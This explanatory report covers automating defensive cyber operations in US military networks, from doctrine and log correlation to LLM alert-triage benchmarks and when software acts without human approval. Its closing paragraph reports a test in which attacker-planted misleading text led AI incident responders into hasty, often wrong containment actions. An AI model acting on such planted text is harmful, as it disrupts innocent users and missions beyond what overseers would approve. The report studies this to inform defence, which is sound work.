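# Autonomous cyber defence inside military networks: what machines can do and where human oversight is still needed

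## What are internal defensive measures, and what would automating them mean?

Internal defensive measures are the actions that armed forces take inside a computer network they protect, usually their own, to find intruders, stop them from spreading and remove them. The term comes from US military doctrine, where the full label is "defensive cyberspace operations – internal defensive measures", or DCO-IDM. Much of the work resembles what a security team does at a bank or a hospital, such as watching logs, noticing odd logins, cutting computers off from the network and resetting passwords. The main difference is that military operations depend on the network, so cutting off the wrong computer can interrupt one.

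Software already does part of this work, and people are debating how much more it should do because attackers now use AI too. Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the US military's networks, told a conference in November 2026 that the department must conduct defensive operations "agentically" or fall behind (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). He also asked the audience to imagine automating a configuration change in their own environment, and called the consequences "non-trivial".

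### Where US doctrine draws the lines

The governing text is Joint Publication 3-12, the US armed forces' manual on cyberspace operations (current edition December 2022). *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer* (Hillebrand and Ault, 2023), a US Army War College teaching text, restates its scheme, in which everything the military does in cyberspace, apart from everyday use such as sending email, falls under one of three missions. Network operations build, run and secure the worldwide Department of Defense Information Network (DODIN) against threats in general. Defensive operations defeat a particular threat that has got past the security measures or is about to. Offensive operations project power into other people's networks.

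Defensive operations further divide into internal defensive measures, which take place within the protected network, and response actions, which take place outside it without the permission of the affected system's owner. Some response actions may amount to a use of force.

Suppose an intruder steals the password of a clerk in a military supply office, logs in, moves from the clerk's computer to several others and starts copying shipping records to a rented server abroad. Requiring a second proof of identity at login might have made the stolen password useless, but that requirement would be part of network operations because it guards against anybody. Internal defensive measures include disabling the clerk's account, isolating the affected computers and blocking the foreign server's address at the military's own firewall. If a US team breaks into the rented server to shut it down without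 the owner's consent, that is a response action. If another team enters the same adversary's networks to disrupt its air defences, with no cyber threat to stop, the mission is offensive.

Planners classify a mission by its intent, so the same technical action can fall under different headings. Hillebrand and Ault list blocking traffic on unused router ports as ordinary network security. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit office, classes closing router ports that an adversary is using as an internal defensive measure. The word "internal" can also mislead, because the network may belong to another country and be on another continent. When a foreign government invites an American team to search its networks for intruders, the doctrine counts the search as an internal measure because the owner has consented.

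The distinction between internal measures and response actions matters for automation because they are authorised differently. Under the 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, since superseded, a standing order authorises internal measures on the DODIN, while each response action needs a properly coordinated military order and attention to its scope and rules of engagement. Automation that can isolate a computer in two seconds would save little time if every isolation needed a new order. According to the same edition, most defensive missions are internal.

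Hillebrand and Ault write that there is no single doctrine for multinational action in cyberspace, that each alliance or coalition develops its own protocols, and that American planners have to allow for their partners' domestic laws and operational limits. An act that a US commander classes as internal defence may need different permission, or have a different name, in an allied headquarters.

### Who does the work

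The Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (DCDC), a component of US Cyber Command that older documents call Joint Force Headquarters-DODIN, is responsible for the whole network. By its own account, DCDC directs network operations and internal defensive measures across 45 "areas of operations", which include combatant commands, the armed services and defence agencies. Stanton commands DCDC and also directs the Defense Information Systems Agency, which supplies much of the shared infrastructure.

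The command, service or agency that runs a stretch of network can generally handle its day-to-day defence on its own authority, unless an action would harm networks outside its responsibility. In that case the Cyber Defense Command directs and synchronises the response. The same limit applies to automated systems. A program allowed to isolate any computer in the supply office should not disable a server that three other commands rely on, even if the intruder is using it.

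Cyber Protection Teams, specialist units that hunt for and remove intruders on friendly networks, can reinforce local staff who need help. They belong to the Cyber Mission Force, which has 133 teams, including offensive and support teams, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Marine Corps modelled new units within its own operating forces on these teams. In the *Marine Corps Gazette* (2018), two Marines, William Hess and Robert Moore, described plans for companies of about 100 people whose technicians would adjust security controls to expose an adversary and then block it.

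GAO counted 434 organisations that conduct cyberspace operations of all kinds, with about 61,000 military and civilian staff and 9,500 contractors. It also counted 23 separate providers of cybersecurity services within the department. This fragmentation makes automation harder, because a response that is safe on one unit's equipment may have a different effect on another's. Stanton said the department would have to make its environment less complex before automating configuration changes.

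### One intrusion, step by step

Hillebrand and Ault list the defender's actions as detect, characterise, fix, contain, clear and recover. A good deal of work comes before detection, so the supply-office intrusion is easier to follow in seven steps, from collecting records to recovery.

Defenders rely on four kinds of tool along the way:

- A central log-analysis platform gathers records from across the network and searches them. The trade name is SIEM, for security information and event management.
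- Endpoint sensors sit on individual computers, report what runs there and can block it.
- A playbook engine carries out response steps that people wrote in advance. Vendors sell it as SOAR, for security orchestration, automation and response.
- Policy enforcement points, such as firewalls and endpoint managers, put a decision into effect on the network.

**Collect.** Logins, program launches and network connections leave records, called telemetry. The log platform gathers these automatically, but people choose which machines report to it. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in other countries, describes an organisation that forwards logs from ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that check passwords, and so cannot see events on the other two. If the clerk's stolen password goes through one of those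 two, the defenders may never see the login. Software could compare the inventory of machines with the list of those that report, and flag any that are missing.

**Correlate.** Correlation means joining the records that belong to one activity. The login, the hop to a file server and the outgoing transfer sit in separate logs, which may use different names for the same field ("src_ip" in one, "sourceAddress" in another) and record times in different time zones. Engineers write the rules for translating and joining the records, and the platform applies them. A learning system could propose links that no existing rule covers.

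**Detect.** The clerk's password is valid, so the login looks normal. The intruder may still be noticed because the account's activity is unusual, such as in its hour, the number of computers it touches or the volume of data leaving. The platform compares activity with a baseline of normal business and raises an alert when something stands out. People have to retune the baseline and the rules as the network changes. The platform will miss the theft if the rules are not sensitive enough, but rules that are too sensitive produce false positives, which are alerts about harmless activity. Software could do more of this retuning.

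In **triage**, an analyst works through the queue of alerts and judges which deserve attention. This is hard because a clerk working late before a deployment can leave much the same trail as someone stealing data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that too many false positives wear teams down until they miss real threats or respond to them late. A machine could gather the evidence around each alert, merge duplicates and rank the rest, leaving the analyst a short list.

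**Decide.** Someone must decide whether this is an intrusion and how to respond, weighing the harm from the theft against the disruption a response would cause. A watch officer can telephone the clerk and ask the supply office whether tonight is a bad night to lose the file server. With a playbook, people settle these questions months ahead for every case that fits its conditions. More adaptive software would settle them on the spot using whatever data it can reach, which would not include a convoy timetable that only a major knows.

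**Act.** The usual aim is containment, which means stopping the intruder from spreading. The Australian guide gives quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials as examples of automated responses; without automation, a person makes these changes by hand. This step is technically easy to automate because an enforcement point accepts commands from a program as readily as from a person. It is also the first step that can break something, since the earlier ones mostly read and sort data. The Centre warns that a badly configured playbook engine may mistake normal behaviour for an incident, isolate the systems involved and disrupt the service they provide.

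To **recover**, the defenders remove whatever the intruder left behind, issue a new password and reconnect the computers. Software can rebuild a machine from a clean copy and run checks on it. People have mostly kept the decision to reconnect, because one surviving back door would let the intruder in again.

The Centre's general advice is that automated actions streamline the work of human responders without replacing them, and that an organisation should get its log analysis right before it buys a playbook engine. This order makes sense because an engine that acts on alerts will take a wrong action whenever an alert is wrong.

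### Playbooks and agents

"Automation" covers very different kinds of software. One kind, the playbook, is a fixed sequence of steps. It might disable any account that logs in to more than five computers within ten minutes, then isolate those computers. A playbook responds to the same alert the same way every time, so people can review and debate it before it is used. But this one would also lock out an administrator installing updates on forty computers, and isolate those computers, unless someone had written an exception.

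A defensive agent chooses its actions based on what it observes. It can be built with reinforcement learning, which trains it by trial and error, usually in a simulated network. At each turn, the agent receives a description of the network's state and picks from a fixed list of actions, such as isolating a computer, restoring one or waiting. The simulator then returns a score, which might include a penalty for each computer the intruder holds and a smaller one for each computer the agent takes offline. Training adjusts the agent until its total score over many simulated attacks stops improving. In the supply office, the agent might leave the clerk's computer connected and isolate the file server because that sequence scored best in training. It would have learned this response without a programmer writing it as a rule, and it could not explain the response in words.

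Other agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Developers connect the model to the defender's tools and instruct it in ordinary language. It can read the alert, query the logs, look up the clerk's leave dates, and draft a response and explain it. Because it does not depend on a fixed list of situations, it can cope with an intrusion that no playbook author foresaw. This also makes its behaviour harder to predict, and the reasons it gives for a choice may not be what produced it.

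These types can be combined. For example, a language-model agent may only select which playbook to start. Armed forces are already moving beyond playbooks. Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that US Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made of AI agents, which people oversee and retrain.

### Who is in the loop

The usual terms for human involvement come from the debate over autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the American version. With a "human in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a "human on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can monitor and halt it. With a "human out of the loop", the weapon needs no further intervention after someone activates it.

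These apply to network defence with one adjustment, because software has usually picked the target already and the person agrees or refuses. *Human approval* therefore means the machine changes nothing until a person consents. Under *human supervision*, it acts at once, and a person can stop or reverse the action. Under *full autonomy*, it acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. If the supply-office alert arrives at three in the morning, a system under human approval wakes the watch officer and waits, while files continue to leave the network. A supervised system isolates the server and tells the officer, who can reconnect it. A fully autonomous system isolates the server, and the staff learn of it when they arrive at work.

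Which of these applies doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. A ten-line playbook that disables accounts overnight with no one on watch is fully autonomous, while even the most capable language-model agent is not if a person has to approve its actions. The setting can also vary within a system. For example, defenders might let a program block a foreign address by itself but require approval before it changes a commander's account.

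### Unintended engagements

The term for the failure that worries people most, "unintended engagements", also comes from weapons policy. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) aims to reduce the failures that could lead to such engagements. A Federation of American Scientists account of the 2012 version quotes its list of causes, which includes human error, coding errors, spoofing and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Each of these has a counterpart in a computer network, so the term is useful here even though the directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities.

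In network defence, an unintended engagement is a defensive action that affects a friendly, civilian or third-party system the defenders did not mean to affect. Isolating the computer of a colleague who was only working late is an example, but isolating the clerk's compromised computer is not, because the defenders intend to isolate it even though it is a friendly system.

That second case begins with a false positive, which is a mistake in detection and only wastes an analyst's time until a person or machine acts on it. An unintended engagement can also follow from a correct detection. For example, there may be a real intruder on the file server, but the same server relays fuel requests for an airfield, and they stop when it goes offline. Or the block on the rented server abroad may work as planned but also cut the supply office off from a civilian contractor whose parts catalogue is hosted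 at the same address.

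## How do machines find an intruder in a military network's data?

The theft from the supply office leaves traces in the logs of the directory server, the file server and the firewall. No single trace proves much, because clerks log in at night, people open files, and large amounts of data leave the network every day. Software has to link the traces before it can assess whether the combined activity looks hostile.

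### Joining the records

The software first rewrites every record into the same fields and the same time zone. For the supply office, the result might look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Source | Who or what | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | Directory server | Account "supply-clerk" on computer SUP-14 | Login accepted |
| 02:21 | File server | User 1187 at address 10.4.7.22 | 3,100 files opened |
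| 02:40 | Firewall | Address 10.4.7.22 | 4 GB sent to an outside server |

No identifier appears in all three rows. To link them, the software looks up user 1187 in the directory and checks which computer had the address 10.4.7.22 at 02:40. The time matters because networks reassign addresses from one computer to another, so a lookup in today's list could link last week's transfer to the wrong computer.

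The software also needs a time window, which is the longest gap allowed between two events that count as related. No single setting suits every attack. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) staged eight attacks on a fictional company's cloud network that lasted from 11 minutes to more than five days. A ten-minute window would break up the longest attack, but extending it to five days would link a lot of unrelated activity.

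Next, the software links the records into a graph. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, some points stand for alerts and others for the things that alerts name, such as accounts, computers and addresses. Lines connect each alert to everything it names. An analyst can then follow the lines from the odd login to SUP-14, then to the alert about the transfer, and then to the rented server. Other systems build a provenance graph, which tracks cause and effect by recording which program started which and what files each one read or wrote.

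Log searches return much less noise when they require the signs of an attack to be linked. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) compared two ways of searching logs for attacks on 40 known software flaws. Searching for each sign separately returned a median of 10 events per flaw, and as many as 600. Requiring the signs to connect through the same running program cut the median to 2.

Finally, the software scores the chain. One simple method scores each event by its rarity and adds up the scores. If an event happens on a fraction *p* of days, its score is −log₁₀ *p*. Suppose the clerk's account logs in at that hour on one day in 50 (a score of 1.7), opens that many files on one day in 200 (2.3) and sends that much data to a new address on one day in 1,000 (3.0). The total is 7.0, which corresponds to a probability of one in ten million if the three events are unrelated. They seldom are.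 A clerk who stays late probably opens more files too, so the real probability is higher. Longer chains also get higher totals because they contain more events, and designers have to correct for that.

Scores can also draw on other evidence. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, describe two research systems: NoDoze, which compares alerts with past activity across such a graph, and HOLMES, which relates alerts to the stages of an attack.

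### Signatures, anomalies and language models

The oldest way to judge activity is to compare it with signatures of known attacks. A signature might be the fingerprint of a malicious file, an address that an adversary has used before, or a series of commands typical of an attack. Checking every event against a signature takes little computing power, and an analyst can see exactly why it matched. But a signature can only catch an attack if someone has already seen that attack, or something like it, and written the rule. Signatures also can't flag an intruder's login if it uses a valid password on an ordinary login page.

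Language models can now do some of the rule-writing. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, gave 26 models reports on intrusions and had each model search a store of logs and write a detection rule. GLM-5.3-flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, got the best overall score, 0.74 out of 1. It scored 0.62 on the part of the test that checks whether the rule picks out the right events, so an engineer would still need to check its rules before using them.

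Anomaly detection compares activity on a network with a baseline of normal activity. It can catch an intruder who uses no malicious software, a practice called "living off the land". This practice became a pressing concern for the US military after the disclosure in May 2023 of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had penetrated American critical infrastructure. But unusual behaviour is often innocent, particularly in armed forces, where a deployment may change a unit's working hours, locations and traffic in the same week. And if an intruder was already inside while the software was learning the baseline, the intruder's activity becomes part of that baseline.

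A language model usually investigates after one of these detectors has raised an alert, and either closes the case or passes it to an analyst. One reason for this order is the amount of computing the model needs. Of the designs Tsegai and colleagues tested, the one that used the fewest tokens (fragments of words) needed about 5,000 per alert. At that rate, investigating 1,000 alerts a day would take about 5 million tokens, while investigating a million events a day would take about 5 billion.

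### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a detector scores 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are hostile. It catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. The detector sounds excellent, but the share of its alerts that are real is:

(20 × 0.99) ÷ (20 × 0.99 + 999,980 × 0.001) = 19.8 ÷ 1,019.8 ≈ 1.9%

The detector raises about 1,000 false alerts for 20 true ones because harmless events outnumber hostile ones by almost 50,000 to one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Catching every hostile event instead of 99% of them would barely help. To make 95% of alerts real, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about one in a million.

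A second signal can do the same. Suppose the first detector monitors logins and another, equally good, monitors the programs running on each computer. If the system raises an alert only when both flag the same event, and their errors are independent, false alerts fall to 999,980 × 0.001 × 0.001, or about one a day. True alerts fall only slightly, to 20 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 19.6, so about 95% of alerts are now real.

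It is hard to make the two detectors independent. If the clerk really is working late before a deployment, the odd login hour, extra programs and large transfer all have the same innocent cause, and they may set off both detectors. How much the second detector helps depends on how often it repeats the first one's false alarms. The table assumes that the second detector still catches 99% of the hostile events.

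| False alarms that the second detector repeats | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 | 95% |
| 1% | 10 | 66% |
| 10% | 100 | 16% |
| 50% | 500 | 4% |

Different detectors can also miss the same attacks. Tsegai and colleagues ran five designs of language-model agent on the same 225 attack alerts, and all five missed 26 of them. Multiplying the five miss rates suggests that all five would have missed only about nine if their mistakes had been independent. Some overlap is unsurprising, since all five designs used the same model and search tools. Defenders who want independent signals therefore need different sources of data, and adding a second program that reads the same logs may achieve little.

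The more harm an action would do, the larger the share of alerts that must be real before a machine may take it automatically. But if only 2% of alerts are real, almost any automatic response would mostly affect innocent users.

### How well do language models judge an alert?

The Pentagon has been looking for a machine to take over the first review of alerts, which is the job of tier one analysts. The Defense Innovation Unit's catalogue entry *Respond Software* describes the aim as a "virtual tier one operator". Several research groups have since tested language models in that role.

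The best results come from small and fairly balanced sets of alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), a study by Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, tested models on 135 alerts. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 98 of the first 100 correctly and 34 of the other 35, and it did not mistake any of the 80 false alarms for an attack. That is impressive, but 80 false alarms are too few to show how often the model would make this mistake. A model with a true error rate of almost 4% could judge all 80 correctly by luck, and at that rate it would still wrongly flag nearly 40 of the 1,000 daily false alerts in the example above.

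In a larger test at Amazon's cloud division, *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) replayed 794 cases based on real incident patterns. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. *SIR-Bench* gives figures of about 85–90% and 70–80% for experienced human analysts, but these come from operational records, not the same cases. About 60% of the test cases were real attacks, compared with about 2% of the alerts in the example's queue of 20 true and 1,000 false. If the agent performed equally well on that queue, it would pass on about 19 true alerts and 266 false ones. The analysts would have a much shorter list, but only about 7% of the alerts on it would be real.

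Tsegai and colleagues made the task more realistic in October 2026 by giving each agent a single alert and leaving it to find the evidence. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a working log platform and drew 1,247 alerts from it, 225 of which were part of an attack. The five agent designs ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

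Judging by the agents' search logs, this is partly because they usually closed a case when their searches returned nothing, although they may only have searched in the wrong place. One common design, which chooses each search based on the results of the last, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records and 30.3% when it found some. Asking an agent to check its own work made things worse. On review, one design corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

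The researchers then built a system of four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, another runs the searches, a third challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a judge either decides or asks for more evidence. The judge requires stronger evidence to close a case than the other designs did. On the same model, this system cut the share of attack alerts missed to 3.1% and raised about 12 false alarms among 1,022 harmless alerts.

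That result calls for caution for two reasons. The researchers tested the new system on the same alerts that had revealed the failures that guided its design, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. A playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, which is better than the four-agent system did. Nobody would have known to write that playbook in advance, but its success on this sample means the sample provides little evidence about subtler intrusions, such as those using a stolen password. Only two of the alerts were about an intruder gaining higher privileges.

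### Can they investigate a whole incident?

Scores on longer investigations have risen quickly. Wu and colleagues' benchmark has 589 test questions. For each one, the agent starts from one alert and must find a fact by searching 57 tables of logs. It scores 1 point for a correct answer and can get partial credit for a wrong one if it found a clue along the way. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 0.293. Microsoft (2025) reported 56.2% for GPT-5 that October, and in the 2026 version of Wu and colleagues' paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest score, 0.606.

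Another widely used test, *CyberSOCEval* (2025), measures how well models interpret reports of what malicious software did in a sealed test environment, and how well they reason about threat intelligence. According to SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, models scored between the teens and the high 20s, in percent, on the malware questions and about 43–53% on the intelligence questions. Guessing would have scored under 2% on either set.

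A model can answer most questions about an incident correctly without working out what happened. Jajodia and colleagues also tested models on 25 full incidents, with 229 questions in total. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions in each incident, but got every answer right in only 8 of the 25. One common cause of failure was that later questions depended on earlier ones. For instance, a model that failed to extract a malicious document from the network traffic could not then analyse it.

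The two most striking results of 2026 seem to contradict each other. In July, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested models on a public investigation exercise about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. In April, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, had given models between 75,000 and 135,000 raw Windows log records and told them to find the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of them on average. (The company behind the test also publicised a figure of 46% for the same model, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*, but on a different measure.)

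The newer model may account for some of the gap, but the tasks also differ greatly. In the July exercise, the agent answered specific questions, and for 23 of the 31 scored questions it also received findings from earlier in the case. The data had been public since 2017, and some models could answer many of the questions without opening the logs, presumably because the answers were in their training data. In the April test, nobody told the model what had happened or where to look, which is closer to the position of a defender who has received no alert. Claude Opus 4.6 is several releases old, so its 3.8% probably understates what current models can do. Even so, a high score on guided questions is weak evidence that a model can find an intruder without guidance.

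Allowing a model more tool calls in a guided investigation does not help much. Kassianik and colleagues found that the strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 tool calls, and that doubling the limit for one weaker model raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

### What the US military has reported

The best-documented military detector is Panoptic Junction, which US Army Cyber Command developed to monitor networks continuously. DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot* describes two stages. The first uses threat intelligence and the department's records from approving IT systems for use to identify the most important risks to the part of the network being monitored. The second uses those priorities to search event logs for anomalies and malicious activity. This is a sensible way to address the base-rate problem, because it concentrates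 the search where an attack is more likely.

*Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), the Army's own account, reports that the prototype detected 87% of malicious activity. Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, who then led the command, told DefenseScoop that any missed detections were either unsuccessful attacks or behaviour that could pass for benign. That may be right, but discounting the misses after the test favours the tool. Neither account gives a false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell what share of the tool's alerts were real. One aim of the 12-month pilot that followed was to reduce false positives. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* quotes the Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, as saying in August 2026 that the tool "does a really good job of identifying potential threats", but gives no figures.

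Cyber Command also uses AI to monitor traffic at points on the DODIN where it expects to see known adversary tactics. Its executive director, Morgan Adamski, said the monitoring had identified "previously unseen malicious activity", according to Digital Watch's *US Cyber Command integrates generative AI for enhanced cybersecurity operations*.

All of these tools need access to the data. At the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the effort to pool data began when Stanton asked where leaders could see operational and security data together. Brian Hermann, who runs the agency's cyber acquisition programmes, told MeriTalk and other reporters that staff found it "siloed in different places around the agency". DISA is now bringing the data into one environment, either by copying it to a central store or by linking the existing stores so that users can search them together. Hermann expected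 DISA to finish by the end of 2026. The project covers DISA's own data, which the agency plans to share with other parts of the department where appropriate. The commands, services and agencies that run the rest of the DODIN keep their own data.

Pooled data can still be hard to use. The U.S. Army already collects its defensive data in a platform called Gabriel Nimbus, but an officer who works on it says in the Army's *Speed as a weapon* that the difficulty was making sense of so much data fast enough to be useful.

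### Why correlation is harder in a defence network

Military networks contain old equipment, such as ship's engine controllers and radar consoles, that may keep few logs. Its owners may be unable to install a modern sensor without certifying the whole system again, so defenders have to infer what the equipment is doing from its network traffic. Clocks on old equipment may also be wrong. If the file server's clock in the supply-office example ran ten minutes slow, the files would appear to have been opened before the intruder logged in, and a rule that matches the events in order would miss the chain.

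Security classification can leave the evidence of an intrusion split between networks. Armed forces keep secret and unclassified material on separate networks and control what passes between them, especially from the more secret side to the less secret one. An intelligence agency might know that the rented server abroad belongs to an adversary, but putting its address into a detector on an unclassified network could reveal that knowledge. If the agency withheld the address, the supply office would have the log entry without knowing whose server it referred to, which analysts on another network would know. Roman mentions a planned Army pilot, PIXIEMIRROR, that would use AI to compare classified threat indicators with unclassified data.

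A ship or a forward headquarters on a narrow satellite link may have to send summaries of its logs, or hold the full records until the link improves. If the records of a login reach the central platform six hours late, the time window for linking them to the theft may have closed. Running the correlation on board avoids the delay, but the software then has data on only the ship's part of an intrusion that may have begun ashore.

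A language model that investigates alerts on a secret or disconnected network often has to run on local computers, because the network cannot send its logs to a commercial AI service. Models that can be downloaded and run locally have done well in recent tests. Tsegai and colleagues' four-agent system did nearly as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small downloadable model, as with GPT-4.1. In Garg and colleagues' rule-writing test, the best downloadable models matched the best closed ones. The highest-scoring downloadable models came from Chinese companies, whose models a NATO military may not want inside a classified network. But Mistral-Large-4, a French model whose developer had promised to release it for download by the end of October 2026, scored 0.68, against 0.71 for the best closed model.

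## Which responses can a machine carry out, and when should it act without approval?

Suppose that by 02:41 the software has linked the odd login in the supply office to the opened files and the transfer abroad. It could respond in several ways, most of them within seconds. Some responses are much harder to undo than others, and some would affect many more people if this was a false alarm and the clerk was just working late.

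### The main responses

The table lists eight common responses. The times are rough and leave out the time needed to decide.

| Response | Time to take effect | Undoing it | What a mistake breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address at the firewall | Seconds | Easy: delete the rule | Anything else at that address, such as a contractor's parts catalogue |
| Stop a process (a running program) | Under a second | Easy to restart, but unsaved work is lost | The program's task, and other programs that rely on it |
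| Isolate a computer | Seconds | Easy while the management link works | One user's work or, on a server, everyone's |
| Disable an account | Seconds to minutes; open sessions may last longer | Easy, unless administrators need that account to do it | One person's access or, if programs share the account, all of those programs |
| Cut off a network segment | Seconds | Easy to order, but systems may need time to resynchronise | Everything inside the segment, and whatever depends on it from outside |
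| Patch a flaw | Minutes to hours | Sometimes easy; at worst, staff restore the machine from a backup | Software that is incompatible with the patch, or a machine that fails to restart |
| Rebuild a computer from a clean copy | Minutes to hours | Impossible unless someone saved the old disk | Data created since the last backup, and evidence of the intrusion |
| Plant decoys (fake files, accounts or computers) | Minutes | Easy: remove them | Very little, apart from false alerts when staff stumble on them |

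Even a change to the network itself takes little time. *Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response for Cross-Sector Threat Detection and Collaborative Containment* (2026) reports that in industrial networks, software issues the command in about 0.8 seconds, and the local equipment typically needs another 4 to 8 seconds to apply and check the change.

The harm from a mistake depends on the target as well as the action. Disabling a clerk's account inconveniences one person, but disabling the account that the backup software uses stops backups across the network, and staff may not notice until they need a backup.

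Many responses also come in a narrower form. Microsoft's security product Defender can disable an account in the directory, which locks the user out everywhere. It can also "contain" the user, which leaves the account active but stops it from reaching computers that Defender protects. In the supply office, the narrower action might keep the intruder off the file server without locking the clerk out of everything else.

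Reversing a command takes seconds, but first someone has to notice the mistake and reach a person who can reverse it. A practitioner's blog post, trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, describes the main risk of automatic isolation as a user on a critical machine who "couldn't reach anyone for 90 minutes". Some effects also remain after the action is reversed. If the file server misses a fuel request while offline, the aircraft will still be behind schedule after the server is reconnected.

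An automated response can have wider consequences when the network controls physical equipment. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) describe a hypothetical attack on an electricity substation. Software may have to isolate the substation's network within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures, but doing so could disrupt neighbouring systems. They write that current practice would typically limit automation to network actions of this kind and require human authorisation before software could alter the relays that protect the grid.

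Research agents have had a similar list of actions for years. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) noted that training environments let agents block addresses, isolate computers, restore them and create decoys. They added that researchers had done little to find out whether these were the right actions to automate.

The US National Security Agency's guidance for the military on automating policy enforcement includes many of these responses. In one scenario, suspicious traffic triggers a playbook that isolates the device, scans it for malicious software and notifies the operations centre. Software also patches a critical application, checks that the patch installed correctly and changes access rules to block similar traffic across the network.

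The guidance calls for an independent audit of automated defensive tasks before anyone uses them in operations. The auditors check, among other things, whether a task achieves its purpose, works reliably and produces adequate logs. Under the guidance, organisations should also be able to roll back rule changes that fail, and some tasks may be unsuitable for automation because of "mission impacts".

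### When acting is better than waiting

Suppose the software can isolate a computer immediately or ask the watch officer first. Waiting gives a real intruder more time, but acting immediately disrupts an innocent user if the alert is false. The choice depends on three quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the attack is real.
- *L* is the extra damage that a real intruder does while approval is pending.
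- *D* is the harm from isolating the computer when there is no attack.

| | Attack is real (probability *p*) | No attack (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0 | *D* |
| Wait for approval | *L* | 0 |

The table shows only the harms that differ between the two choices. It leaves out the disruption from isolating the computer when the attack is real, because the officer will isolate it anyway.

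On average, waiting costs *pL* and acting costs (1 − *p*)*D*. Acting without approval is therefore better when:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*D*

Rearranging gives the confidence threshold:

*p* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *L*)

If one unit of harm is the harm from wrongly isolating one laptop, then *D* = 1 for the clerk's computer. If an intruder does 50 units of damage while the officer decides, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. For a server that flights depend on, *D* might be 200, and the threshold would be 200 ÷ 250, or 80%.

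At the 2% threshold, isolating a laptop prevents about as much harm as it does, even though about 49 of every 50 laptops isolated at that confidence would belong to innocent users. For the example detector in the previous section, which raised about 1,000 false alerts a day for 20 real ones, isolating a laptop for every alert would do about 1,000 units of harm a day and prevent 20 × 50 = 1,000.

No headquarters would accept losing 1,000 laptops a day. The formula applies to each action separately, but harm grows faster than the number of actions once the help desk has a backlog and whole offices stop working. A threshold that makes sense for one laptop must therefore be combined with a limit on how many the software may isolate at once.

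Faster approval raises the threshold. If the officer takes half as long and *L* falls to 25, the server's threshold rises to 200 ÷ 225, or 89%. A command could therefore put a second officer on the night watch instead of giving software more authority over its servers.

How much damage a faster approval prevents depends on how far the intruder has got. Cutting the approval time from an hour to half an hour won't protect the shipping records if the intruder needs only ten minutes to copy them, but it could prevent the whole theft if the intruder is still looking for the file server.

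The software can also keep watching to gather more evidence. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) presents a method that computes strategies for when to stop watching and either trigger an automated response or alert a human operator.

### What the formula assumes

The server's 80% threshold assumes that the officer always decides correctly. If a tired officer instead approves isolation for one false alarm in five, waiting prevents fewer wrongful isolations and the threshold falls to 76%. If the officer also rejects isolation in one real attack in ten, and each rejection leads to a net 500 units of further damage, the threshold falls to about 62%.

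The formula also works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the alerts rated at 80% are real. Suppose the software rates a group of alerts at 85%, but only 60% are real. Isolating the flight server on one of these alerts does an average of 80 units of harm to prevent 30. The same error would not change the decision for a laptop, because 60% is still far above its 2% threshold. Calibration matters most for the systems where disruption does the most harm.

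Language models have not always been cautious enough. *OpenSec* (January 2026) tested models as incident responders and included misleading text planted by attackers. False-positive rates ranged from 45% to 82.5%. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate and took containment action in every case, only 27% of the way through the episode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate and acted in 62.5% of cases, 70% of the way through. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates are out of date, but the gap between the two models suggests that developers need to measure how readily each model acts before giving it any authority.

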